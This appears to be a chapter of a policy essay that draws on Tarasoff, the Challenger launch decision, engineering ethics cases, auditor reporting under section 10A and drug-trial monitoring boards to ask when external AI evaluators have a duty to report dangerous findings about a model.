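The case reached the court before any trial, so the justices took the facts from the complaints of Tatiana Tarasoff's parents. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California, Berkeley hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana. Moore and two colleagues decided to have Poddar committed for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and told them to take no steps to confine Poddar.

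Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after she got back, he went to her home and killed her. She had returned reasonably believing that she was safe. Being more careful would hardly have helped her, because the evidence that she was in danger was what Poddar had said in a private consultation.

The therapists had told the police about the danger, but the parents argued that this was not enough. The court held that they could sue over the failure to warn Tatiana or someone likely to tell her, but not over the failure to confine Poddar, because a California statute protected public employees from such claims.

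The court relied on an exception to the usual rule for bystanders. The exception applies to anyone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, but they were treating Poddar, which the court decided was enough. It compared them to doctors whom other courts had held liable for failing to tell a patient's family that he had a contagious disease. It also cited a case in which the Veterans Administration found a mental patient work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's history. The farmer let the patient come and go as he liked, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. A federal court held the government liable.

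The campus police knew much the same about the threat as Poddar's therapists did, but the court held that the police had no duty to warn Tatiana, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. Only the therapists could be liable for not warning her.

A lawyer would have to stretch *Tarasoff* a long way to argue that an external evaluator owes care to the people a model may harm because the evaluator has a working relationship with the source of the danger. The court's examples of the duty came from medicine, where a doctor has taken responsibility for a patient's condition. An evaluator that runs tests for three weeks has not taken responsibility for a model in the same way. Tatiana was also one identifiable person with an address, whereas a model's potential victims may be millions of strangers.

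### Why confidentiality gave way

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult, and required only the skill that other therapists would ordinarily show. It also thought that the strength of evidence a therapist needs depends on what he will do with it. California required proof beyond reasonable doubt before confining someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, because confinement takes away a person's liberty. A mistaken warning does much less damage, so the court was willing to accept some unnecessary warnings to save lives. Similarly, in the invented release decision, an evaluator needed much weaker evidence to ask for a further check than for a delay.

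The therapists also argued that patients will not speak freely unless they trust their therapist to keep what they say secret. The court agreed that the public has an interest in effective treatment, but weighed that against the public's interest in not being attacked. It concluded: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California's legislature had already made an exception to that privilege, which keeps therapists' conversations with patients out of court, for cases where a patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent harm. The American Medical Association's ethical principles also let doctors reveal a confidence to protect other people.

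That sentence makes the exception sound broader than it is. Patients often express violent thoughts that they never act on, and the court did not want therapists to report them routinely. A therapist may disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and must do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as he can. His duty is to take reasonable care to protect the victim, which might mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the case. An evaluator could likewise tell a company at risk that a model can break into a certain kind of server, without disclosing how the developer trained the model.

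Justice Mosk agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The therapists had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill, and Mosk thought that a therapist who makes such a prediction has a duty to warn. But the majority also imposed a duty on therapists who fail to predict violence that, by the standards of their profession, they should have predicted. Mosk objected that no reliable standards for predicting violence existed. His rule is fairer to an evaluator in a field with few settled tests, because a court would not judge the evaluator in hindsight for missing something. However, unlike the majority's rule, it also rewards therapists for not asking questions that might lead them to predict violence.

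### The fear that patients would stop talking

Justice Clark, joined by one colleague, thought the decision would get people killed. He first pointed to the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, which made many treatment records confidential and had no exception for a threat to a private citizen. A patient could sue over an unlawful disclosure, so Clark thought therapists now faced liability whether they spoke or kept quiet. The majority replied that the act did not cover what Poddar had told Moore.

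Clark's argument about consequences matters more here. He expected some potentially violent people to avoid therapy if their therapist might report them, and others to come but hold back what the therapist needed to hear. Even patients who spoke openly might benefit less, because treatment depends on trust and a warning would destroy it. He added that therapists worried about being sued would confine harmless patients as a precaution. He predicted that the duty would increase violence overall.

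A duty to warn could lead to more attacks if it made patients less willing to talk. As an invented example, suppose that 100 patients a year tell their therapists about serious plans to attack someone, and that ordinary confidential treatment prevents 60 of the attacks. With a duty to warn, therapists prevent 80% of the attacks they hear about. If 90 patients still talk, therapists prevent 72 attacks, 12 more than without the duty. If only 70 still talk, they prevent 56, and the duty has done harm even though therapists prevent a larger share of the attacks they hear about. The break-even point is 75 patients.

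The economist Griffin Edwards looked for this effect in homicide statistics. American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, and Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the laws' effect. His fixed-effects model compares changes within each state over time, so that lasting differences between states do not distort the result. He found that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 0.4 killings a year per 100,000 people, or 5%. In a state with 10 million residents, that would mean about 40 more killings a year. The estimate held up when Edwards changed the details of the model and ran falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

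If Edwards is right, the laws cost many more lives than anyone could plausibly claim they saved. But there are several reasons to doubt the size of the estimate:

- A state's homicide rate counts killings by everyone, and most killers are not therapy patients. For the duty to raise the whole rate by 5%, it would have to drive away or silence a surprising number of people whom confidential treatment would have stopped from killing.
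- A homicide rate can't show why killings rose. Patients avoiding therapy is one explanation, but establishing it would take evidence about who sought treatment and what they said there.
- Many states adopted these laws in the 1980s and 1990s, when homicide rose and fell sharply for other reasons, including the crack cocaine trade. A fixed-effects model does not remove these influences if they hit different states at different times.
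- Econometricians have since found that such models can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time, because states that adopted early end up serving as the comparison for those that adopted late.

The study is still a good reason to take Clark's fear seriously, because it found the effect he predicted. It is much weaker evidence that mandatory warnings cause 5% more killings.

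Whether the same thing could happen in AI depends on whom the evaluator warns. Poddar was the source of both the information and the danger, so warning Tatiana meant breaking his confidence. When a developer has misjudged its own model, however, the evaluator can warn the developer without breaking a confidence. Most developers would want to know, although some may not want a written warning that could later be used against them in court. Clark's argument is stronger against a duty to bypass the developer and warn a regulator or the public. Developers can usually choose whether to give evaluators access, and one that expects them to report everything could give them less access, or none. A law requiring developers to accept outside testing would make it harder to withhold access, but therapy has no equivalent, because nobody can force a patient to confide.

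### The night before the Challenger launch

In *Tarasoff*, the therapists warned someone who could have helped but did not. Something similar happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, found that a joint in one of the two booster rockets had failed. Rubber O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joint while the rocket burned.

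Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, were worried about the cold because a cold rubber O-ring is harder and takes longer to move into place and seal the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Afterwards Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the two rings of a joint, which showed that hot gas had got past the first one. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

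But the evidence was inconclusive. Some gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), though Boisjoly thought the traces it left were fainter and smaller. When NASA managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Since October he had been trying to get better data on how cold rubber behaves.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening of 27 January from testimony. In a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol raised its concerns, and one NASA manager understood that it wanted a delay. In a second conference at 8:45, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but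 would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs. Both gave up because nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

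Thiokol's managers told NASA of their new position at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Marshall's managers could therefore believe that the engineers had changed their minds, although Boisjoly and Thompson had not.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that it would not work, and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Even in that cold, five of the joints held and only one failed, so an engineer who "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. A developer that won't delay a release until an evaluator proves the model will cause harm is making a similar demand, because even excellent evidence of a 10% risk can't prove that a disaster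 will happen.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the NASA managers' reaction had much effect on him. Still, an evaluator paid by a developer should notice that Thiokol changed its advice within about half an hour of strong criticism from NASA's managers, who never ordered it to.

### The officials who decided without knowing

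Mulloy and Reinartz did not have the final say on the launch. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, were above them. After the first conference, Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to.

Shortly after Thiokol reversed its advice, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships meant to recover the boosters from the sea. High winds had driven the ships off station, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. They did not mention the O-rings, although Aldrich could stop the launch. Mulloy later said that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, and that his level had resolved it.

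Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, overheard part of this call. He had argued against launching even after his company changed its position, and the NASA managers had told him that the decision was not his concern but that they would pass on his comments in an advisory capacity. McDonald did not ask for the phone, but he had some reason to think that Aldrich would hear about the O-rings without him.

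William Lucas, the director of Marshall, did hear about them. Reinartz and Mulloy came to his motel room at about 7 p.m. on 27 January and told him that Thiokol was worried about the seals in the cold. Lucas asked them to keep him informed, but heard nothing more until about 5 a.m., when he was told that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern, that everyone had since settled it, and that there was a signed recommendation to launch. Lucas was outside the chain of officials who approved launches, and he told neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore. When the commission's chairman asked Aldrich and Jesse Moore, along with the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center, whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected, all four said no.

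They had been missing information since before that night. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a primary ring failed to seal on a 1985 flight, NASA restricted later launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row. Jesse Moore, Aldrich and the launch director did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The booster project had also decided that erosion of the rings was not an "anomaly", so it never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. These officials made a reasonable mistake, because the paperwork they saw showed no problem with the boosters.

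The commission found it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. These included the history of the O-rings, Thiokol's original recommendation, the engineers' continuing opposition, and a separate warning about ice from Rockwell, another contractor. It is therefore hard to tell how much one more sentence in the call to Aldrich would have mattered. The officials' testimony that they would have stopped the launch is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because almost anyone would say that after seven deaths. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. But he also admitted knowing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against flying below 53°F, and he did not pass that on.

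Better evidence comes from what managers said before the accident. Hardy said during the conference that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, and Lovingood told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Aldrich and Jesse Moore would probably have taken a similar view. The delay might have been short, since Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. However, Mulloy thought that a firm rule against flying below 53°F might prevent launches until April.

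An evaluator that relies on its usual contact at the developer can make the engineers' mistake. The contact may pass on a conclusion without the evidence, or describe a concern as resolved without mentioning that some people still disagree. It is safer to find out who will approve the release, write to that person directly, and ask for a reply. If the evaluator's own researchers disagree about whether the model is dangerous, it should mention that too.

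### The apartment building

Engineers have written rules about what to do when someone overrules them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, publishes a code of ethics, and its Board of Ethical Review applies the code to particular cases. NSPE's *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989) covers one of these, case 89-7. A client selling a 60-year-old apartment building hires a structural engineer to inspect it, and the engineer agrees to keep his report confidential. People are living in the building, and the client plans to sell it without repairs.

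The engineer finds the structure sound. But the client tells him in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems violate the building codes. These systems are outside the engineer's field, but he can see that the defects might injure the occupants, and he tells the client so. He mentions the conversation briefly in his report and tells nobody else.

Here the client already knows about the danger, but the tenants mistakenly assume that the building's systems are safe. They are in Tatiana's position, and telling the client again won't protect them.

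The board decided that the engineer acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities. One section of the code forbade engineers to disclose a client's confidential business information without consent and listed no exceptions. The board read it together with another section, which allowed disclosure when the law or the code required it. A third section made public safety an engineer's primary obligation. It required engineers to notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if their judgment was overruled when the public was in danger. Because the code elsewhere called public safety "paramount", the board concluded that safety took precedence over confidentiality.

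The board also relied on an earlier case about an engineer who thought a project would be dangerous to build without a full-time representative on site. The client said a representative would be too expensive, and the engineer carried on working without protest. The board thought he should have insisted on the representative or refused to continue. In its view, both engineers "went along" with something they believed was unsafe.

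The opinion barely explains how the client overruled the engineer. The client had already made clear that he would not fix anything when the engineer told him that the defects were dangerous. This reasonably counts as overruling him, but the board could have required the engineer to give the client a last chance by saying that he would report the defects unless someone repaired them. The board also didn't discuss whether an engineer should report a danger outside his own field. He probably should, provided that he says how he learned of it, because he can tell a building inspector what the client admitted without diagnosing the electrical system himself.

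NSPE's board considered a similar case the next year. A building owner's lawyer had hired an engineer as an expert witness against the tenants. The engineer found structural defects that he believed put the tenants in immediate danger, but the lawyer told him to keep this secret because it was part of a lawsuit. The board decided that he was wrong to obey. The tenants did not know about the danger, since their lawsuit was about other problems.

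NSPE's current *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in 2019, keeps the same structure. An engineer whose judgment is overruled when life or property is in danger must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers must also include all relevant information in their reports and tell clients when they think a project will fail. If a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

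If Thiokol's engineers had followed the rule about overruled judgment on the night before the launch, they would have told NASA, as the client, that they still disagreed. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could, and said managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then make their own decision. That view is sensible for most business decisions, but it works badly when managers pass on the decision without the advice, because the people at the next level then don't know there was anything to decide.

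### How far the engineers' rules reach AI evaluators

NSPE's board only gives guidance, but state licensing boards can take away an engineer's licence. Many of them have conduct rules similar to NSPE's, so an engineer who hides a serious danger may lose the right to practise. The rules also protect honest engineers, because a building owner who wants a danger kept quiet can't easily find a more discreet engineer when every licensed engineer has much the same duty. And an owner who signs a confidentiality agreement with an engineer has some reason to expect that it won't cover a threat to the tenants' lives.

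AI evaluators have no licensing body. In June 2026, the trade association techUK noted in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems are safe and work as intended, had no professional body to set and uphold standards. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's willingness to report problems can look for another evaluator or use none.

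The British government is trying to change this. Its technology department, DSIT, promised in its September 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics. The group started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for British computing, and techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* describes its work on the profession as under way. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the code among the results due in the first year, along with a process for registering practitioners. The code will bind only the people who sign up to it, and the worst penalty may be removal from a register.

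In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, published guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose an evaluation, design it, write the code and fix faults (NAAIMES, 2026). An evaluator that follows it should be less likely to raise a false alarm. But the guidance only describes best practice, and no evaluator would lose a licence for ignoring it.

The closest thing to an engineers' code is the general code of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which intends it for everyone who works on AI and particularly for its own members. AAAI adapted it from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery. Under that earlier code, computing professionals should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. A researcher at an evaluation organisation could cite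 this when arguing with a manager, but it would be much less useful against a developer threatening to sue over a broken contract.

Case 89-7 therefore doesn't bind AI evaluators, except perhaps the few who are licensed engineers. Its reasoning still applies to them, because people affected by a model are usually even less able to inspect it than tenants are to inspect a building's electrical system. The engineer could call a building inspector with the power to order repairs, but an evaluator may struggle to find an official who can both understand its finding and act on it. An evaluator also can't count on a professional code to limit its promise of secrecy, so it should negotiate an exception for serious dangers before it signs the contract. At that stage the developer doesn't know what the tests will find, so refusing would be harder to justify.

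## Outside reviewers with a duty to speak: company auditors and drug-trial monitors

An evaluator that negotiates an exception to its promise of secrecy has to decide what terms to ask for. Company auditors and the boards that monitor drug trials already work under written rules for such exceptions. These outsiders may learn something that the people relying on their work do not know, such as that a company has invented part of its profits or that a drug is killing patients whom doctors expected it to save.

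### What an auditor must do after finding a crime

American public companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their financial statements. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells the firm what to do if it finds signs that the company has broken the law. Under the text in the U.S. Code, an illegal act is a violation of any law or binding regulation, so the duty covers bribery or illegal dumping as well as false accounting. It works in stages:

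1. The auditor comes across information indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. It must work out whether one is likely and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee knows. This is a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and its auditor.
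3. The auditor reports directly to the whole board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts (one large enough to matter to investors), that senior managers have not put things right in time and the board has not made them do so, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to change its usual audit report or resign.
4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
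5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead of staying on, but it must still send the report.

If an auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the board must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has seen no notice by then, it must write to the SEC by the end of Wednesday.

An auditor under section 10A has to check that the audit committee knows about the problem, and later needs written proof that the board has told the SEC. The company gets a chance to correct the problem before the regulator hears about it, but the managers who may have caused it cannot keep it to themselves. By contrast, the night before the Challenger launch, two NASA managers decided whether the officials above them needed to hear about the O-rings.

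At the last stage, the law protects the audit firm from private liability for any finding or conclusion in the report it sends to the SEC. A firm that wilfully fails to send the report may have to pay a civil penalty.

Section 10A also requires every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts. This makes it harder for auditors to avoid their duty to speak by not asking questions.

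Under section 10A, the duty to go to the regulator depends on how much the illegal act affects the company's accounts. This limit matters a great deal for physical dangers, because a company can illegally endanger people without changing its accounts much. In that case the auditor has to tell only management and the audit committee. If the danger breaks no law, the section doesn't apply at all. An AI evaluator may well find that a model is dangerous even though its developer has done nothing illegal, so a rule for evaluators would need a threshold based on harm.

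### Why so few reports reach the SEC

Auditors rarely get to the final stages. The SEC received 29 section 10A reports between 1996 and mid-May 2003, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. More recent evidence is indirect. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement Without Change* (2024), a notice about renewing the paperwork for these reports, estimated that they add five hours of work a year in total. The SEC warned that such estimates do not come from a representative survey, but five hours would not cover many reports.

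The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accounting profession's main membership body, told the GAO that managers or directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it, often with lawyers' help, so the later stages never begin. This is plausible, since a board that knows the auditor will otherwise go to the SEC has a strong reason to act. If so, the last stage can be useful even though hardly any cases reach it.

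SEC officials were less sure. In GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), which covered the first six reports, they suggested that auditors were sometimes deciding that no report was necessary. The accountants disagreed. The SEC had identified seven other cases in which an auditor might have had a duty to report to it. Three became enforcement cases, and in the other four the SEC saw no sign of illegal acts that required a report.

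Representative John Dingell, who had asked for both counts, called the later figures "abysmal". In a letter on the website of the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003), he noted that the SEC had brought 150 accounting cases in 14 months and asked where the missing reports were. The comparison suggests that some auditors may have failed to report fraud they knew about, but many of those cases may not have met all the conditions for a report. Auditors may also have failed to detect the fraud in the first place.

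Auditors miss many frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, found that auditors revealed 14% of them. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. The figure for auditors probably understates what they achieve, because a fraud that an auditor stops early and privately may never become a reported case.

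The outcomes of the 29 reports suggest another explanation. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against 8 of the companies, was still investigating 10, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. The GAO explains that the SEC closed some cases because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business, so even those reports were not necessarily false alarms. With so few clear mistakes, auditors may have been reporting only when they were nearly certain. That protects innocent companies, but it also means the SEC never hears about many cases where it would have been sensible to ask questions.

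An auditor might also leave before it has to reach a formal conclusion. The SEC looks for this by reading the forms that companies file when they change auditors, about 2,800 in the 2002 fiscal year. By May 2003, it had filed seven actions against auditors for failing to report. In five of these, the auditors agreed to be suspended from practising before the SEC for one to ten years.

### The client pays the auditor

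The most obvious objection to relying on auditors is that the company they check pays them. An auditor that reports its client may lose that client and frighten off others, so it has a financial reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favor. An evaluator that depends on income from a few AI developers has the same problem.

Congress tried to weaken this incentive in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The company still pays the auditor, but the audit committee chooses the auditor, sets the fee and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. Committee members must be independent directors and cannot take consulting fees from the company. Section 10A now bans auditors from selling most other services to clients they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if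 the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

These rules make it harder for an angry manager to punish an auditor, but the conflict remains because the audit firm still wants to keep the client. An experiment on pollution audits in India shows how much more a change in payment might achieve. In Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. These plants could not choose their auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, independent technicians rechecked a random sample of their readings, and in the second year auditors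 earned more for being accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Some audits sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Auditors in the changed group were 80% less likely to make such a false report, and the plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were more truthful about the plants in the changed group, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people.

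The old system already limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant and threatened to disqualify auditors who cheated. Those safeguards closely resemble some of the American ones, and they were not enough. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered most, and American accounting firms have larger reputations to lose than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat. The experiment is strong evidence that payment can corrupt outside review, but weaker evidence about how badly it corrupts American financial audits.

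### Why only the monitoring board sees the results

Drug-trial monitors face a different difficulty. In a typical trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. A data and safety monitoring board, a committee of outside experts, reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) explain that the board is generally the only group that sees outcomes by treatment; the sponsor (the company or agency behind the trial), the investigators and the regulators do not see them. Board members should not represent the sponsor or invest in it, and the sponsor should pay them no more than ordinary consultants' rates.

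The board therefore knows something important about patients' safety that their own doctors don't. It usually keeps quiet, with good reason, because early results are often wrong. In a trial of hormone therapy in 2,700 women with heart disease, those taking hormones had 1.8 times the placebo group's risk of coronary heart disease after one year, but after four years the risk was almost the same in both groups. In a trial of the heart drug atenolol, early figures suggested that it was killing people, but once the trial had followed 16,000 patients, deaths were 15% lower among those on the drug.

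If the atenolol doctors had seen the early figures, many would probably have taken their patients off the drug. The trial would then have had too few patients left to show that the early figures were misleading, and doctors might have gone on avoiding a treatment that saves lives. A promising early result can do similar damage, because patients on the placebo will want the drug. Disclosing results too early can therefore replace one mistaken belief with another and ruin the trial, which is the best way to find out the truth.

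Repeated checking adds to the problem. A result that would arise by chance 5% of the time in one check is much more likely to turn up at least once in five checks. Boards therefore agree on statistical boundaries in advance. A common method requires very strong evidence early in the trial, when a few deaths can change the result, and relaxes the standard towards the end.

A drug trial can require weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. In a heart-failure trial of the drug metoprolol, the boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at every interim check, while the boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. (A standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move a result.) Doctors had feared that drugs of this type might harm such patients, so it made sense to stop sooner if the results supported that fear. The drug turned out to work, and the trial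 crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested many heart doctors' belief in the 1980s that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. People who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. The drugs encainide and flecainide were very good at suppressing these beats, and many doctors prescribed them to patients who had few or no symptoms.

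DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, trace the flaw in this reasoning to doctors' use of extra heartbeats as a surrogate, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. A drug can improve the surrogate and still kill the patient. An AI developer that treats a good score on a safety test as proof of safety takes a similar risk.

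It is debatable how reasonable the mistake was. The link between extra beats and death was real, the drugs did suppress the beats, and a pilot study had found no major toxicity. But earlier trials had not shown that such drugs reduced deaths, and some doctors suspected that they could cause fatal heart rhythms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that drug companies' money heavily biased this research. If Holman is right, an ordinary doctor reading the journals might still have made a reasonable mistake, but a company that had shaped the evidence would have a much weaker excuse.

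The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST, which began enrolling patients in June 1987. The target was 4,400 heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats, which was the response their doctors hoped for. Researchers then randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo.

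The investigators had designed the statistical analysis to detect a benefit. Before enrolment began, the monitoring board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with 19 sudden deaths among the 571 patients taking the drugs and 3 among the 576 in the other group. The board had chosen to see the groups only as "Drug X" and "Drug Y" to stay objective, and it did not ask which was which. It decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on and planned to meet again in six months.

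The board was probably right not to stop the trial, because the clinics had not yet reported all the deaths. The reported split of 19 to 3 would have crossed the boundary for harm, and if the treatment made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 1,200 trials. With complete reports, the figures for that date would have been 22 and 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 20 trials. The board was less clearly right not to find out which group was which. Finding out would have revealed nothing to anyone outside the board, and it could have led the clinics to search for missing reports months earlier.

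The trial's coordinating centre kept checking the figures every month, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the gap had widened. On 2 March the board held a conference call and learned which group was taking the drugs. It asked for a search for unreported deaths and a check of the treatment codes, since swapped labels would have reversed the conclusion. By the time it met again on 16 and 17 April, 33 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes were 56 on the drugs and 22 on the placebos. The board recommended stopping both drugs.

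The checks took six and a half weeks, and a rough calculation suggests that the delay may have led to about five extra deaths. Over an average of ten months, about 34 more of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died than the placebo group's death rate would predict. That is three or four extra deaths a month, if the danger was constant. This was a lot of harm to risk for the sake of certainty, although a mistaken announcement could also have led to deaths if the drugs had turned out to work.

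The board told the sponsor the same day it made its decision, and the lead investigators heard the next day. Drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden, where the trial had clinics, also heard immediately. Many people outside the trial were taking the drugs, so the public had to know too. At a press conference on 25 April, covered by the trade publication Pink Sheet, the chairman of the trial's steering committee said that the drugs made death or cardiac arrest about two and a half times as likely.

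The final count, which included late reports and patients whom doctors had revived, confirmed the result:

| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The board would have been wrong if it had announced in April 1989 that moricizine was safe. The results at that point slightly favoured the drug, so the board let that part of the trial continue with a new design. In the original design, every patient took an active drug in the weeks before the main study, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused deaths in that period. The new design included a placebo from the start. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on the placebo, and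 the board stopped that part too.

### A monitoring board and a vaccine maker disagree

A board's usual reason for silence disappears once the sponsor publishes results. In March 2021 the board overseeing AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial objected to figures the company had published. The objection became public, and critics said this damaged trust in the vaccine.

The critics reasonably worried that people who heard experts dispute a vaccine's figures might decide that it didn't work, even if the correction turned out to be small, and that some might refuse a vaccine that would have protected them. But doctors, regulators and the public have seen the figures too, and may also have been misled. A private letter to the company won't correct their beliefs unless the company publishes a correction. If it doesn't, and the board's objection comes out later, people may trust both the company and the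 board less.

A board can reduce the damage by giving the company a short deadline to correct its figures. If the company misses the deadline, a regulator could publish the objection together with the corrected numbers, so that people learn of the error and its size at the same time. The same approach would suit an evaluator that believes a developer has published a misleading safety result.

### Five features of a workable duty

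Together, audits and drug trials suggest that a duty to report should specify who receives the report, how strong the evidence must be, how soon the reviewer must act, what legal protection the reviewer has, and what happens if the recipient does nothing.

If the rules name a recipient in advance, the reviewer doesn't have to find someone willing to listen. Section 10A reports go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which passes them to the enforcement division. The reports are not public, so a false alarm does less harm to the company than it would in a press release. An evaluator could similarly agree with a developer to send serious findings to a particular board member as well as to the safety team.

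The threshold should also be set before anyone knows the results. Shifting the burden of proof, as happened to Thiokol, is harder when both sides have already written down what counts as enough evidence. The CAST board called its boundary for harm advisory because it wanted to use its judgment about incomplete data. That flexibility is sensible if the board has to explain why it is waiting. Asking for another test and stopping a release may also need separate thresholds.

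Deadlines are less effective if they start too late. The one-day limits in section 10A apply only after the auditor has reported to the board. Before that, the auditor must act "as soon as practicable", which leaves room for a long investigation. CAST's board planned to meet twice a year, and might have learned about the worsening results much later if the coordinating centre had not been checking every month. An AI evaluator's deadline should probably depend on the release date.

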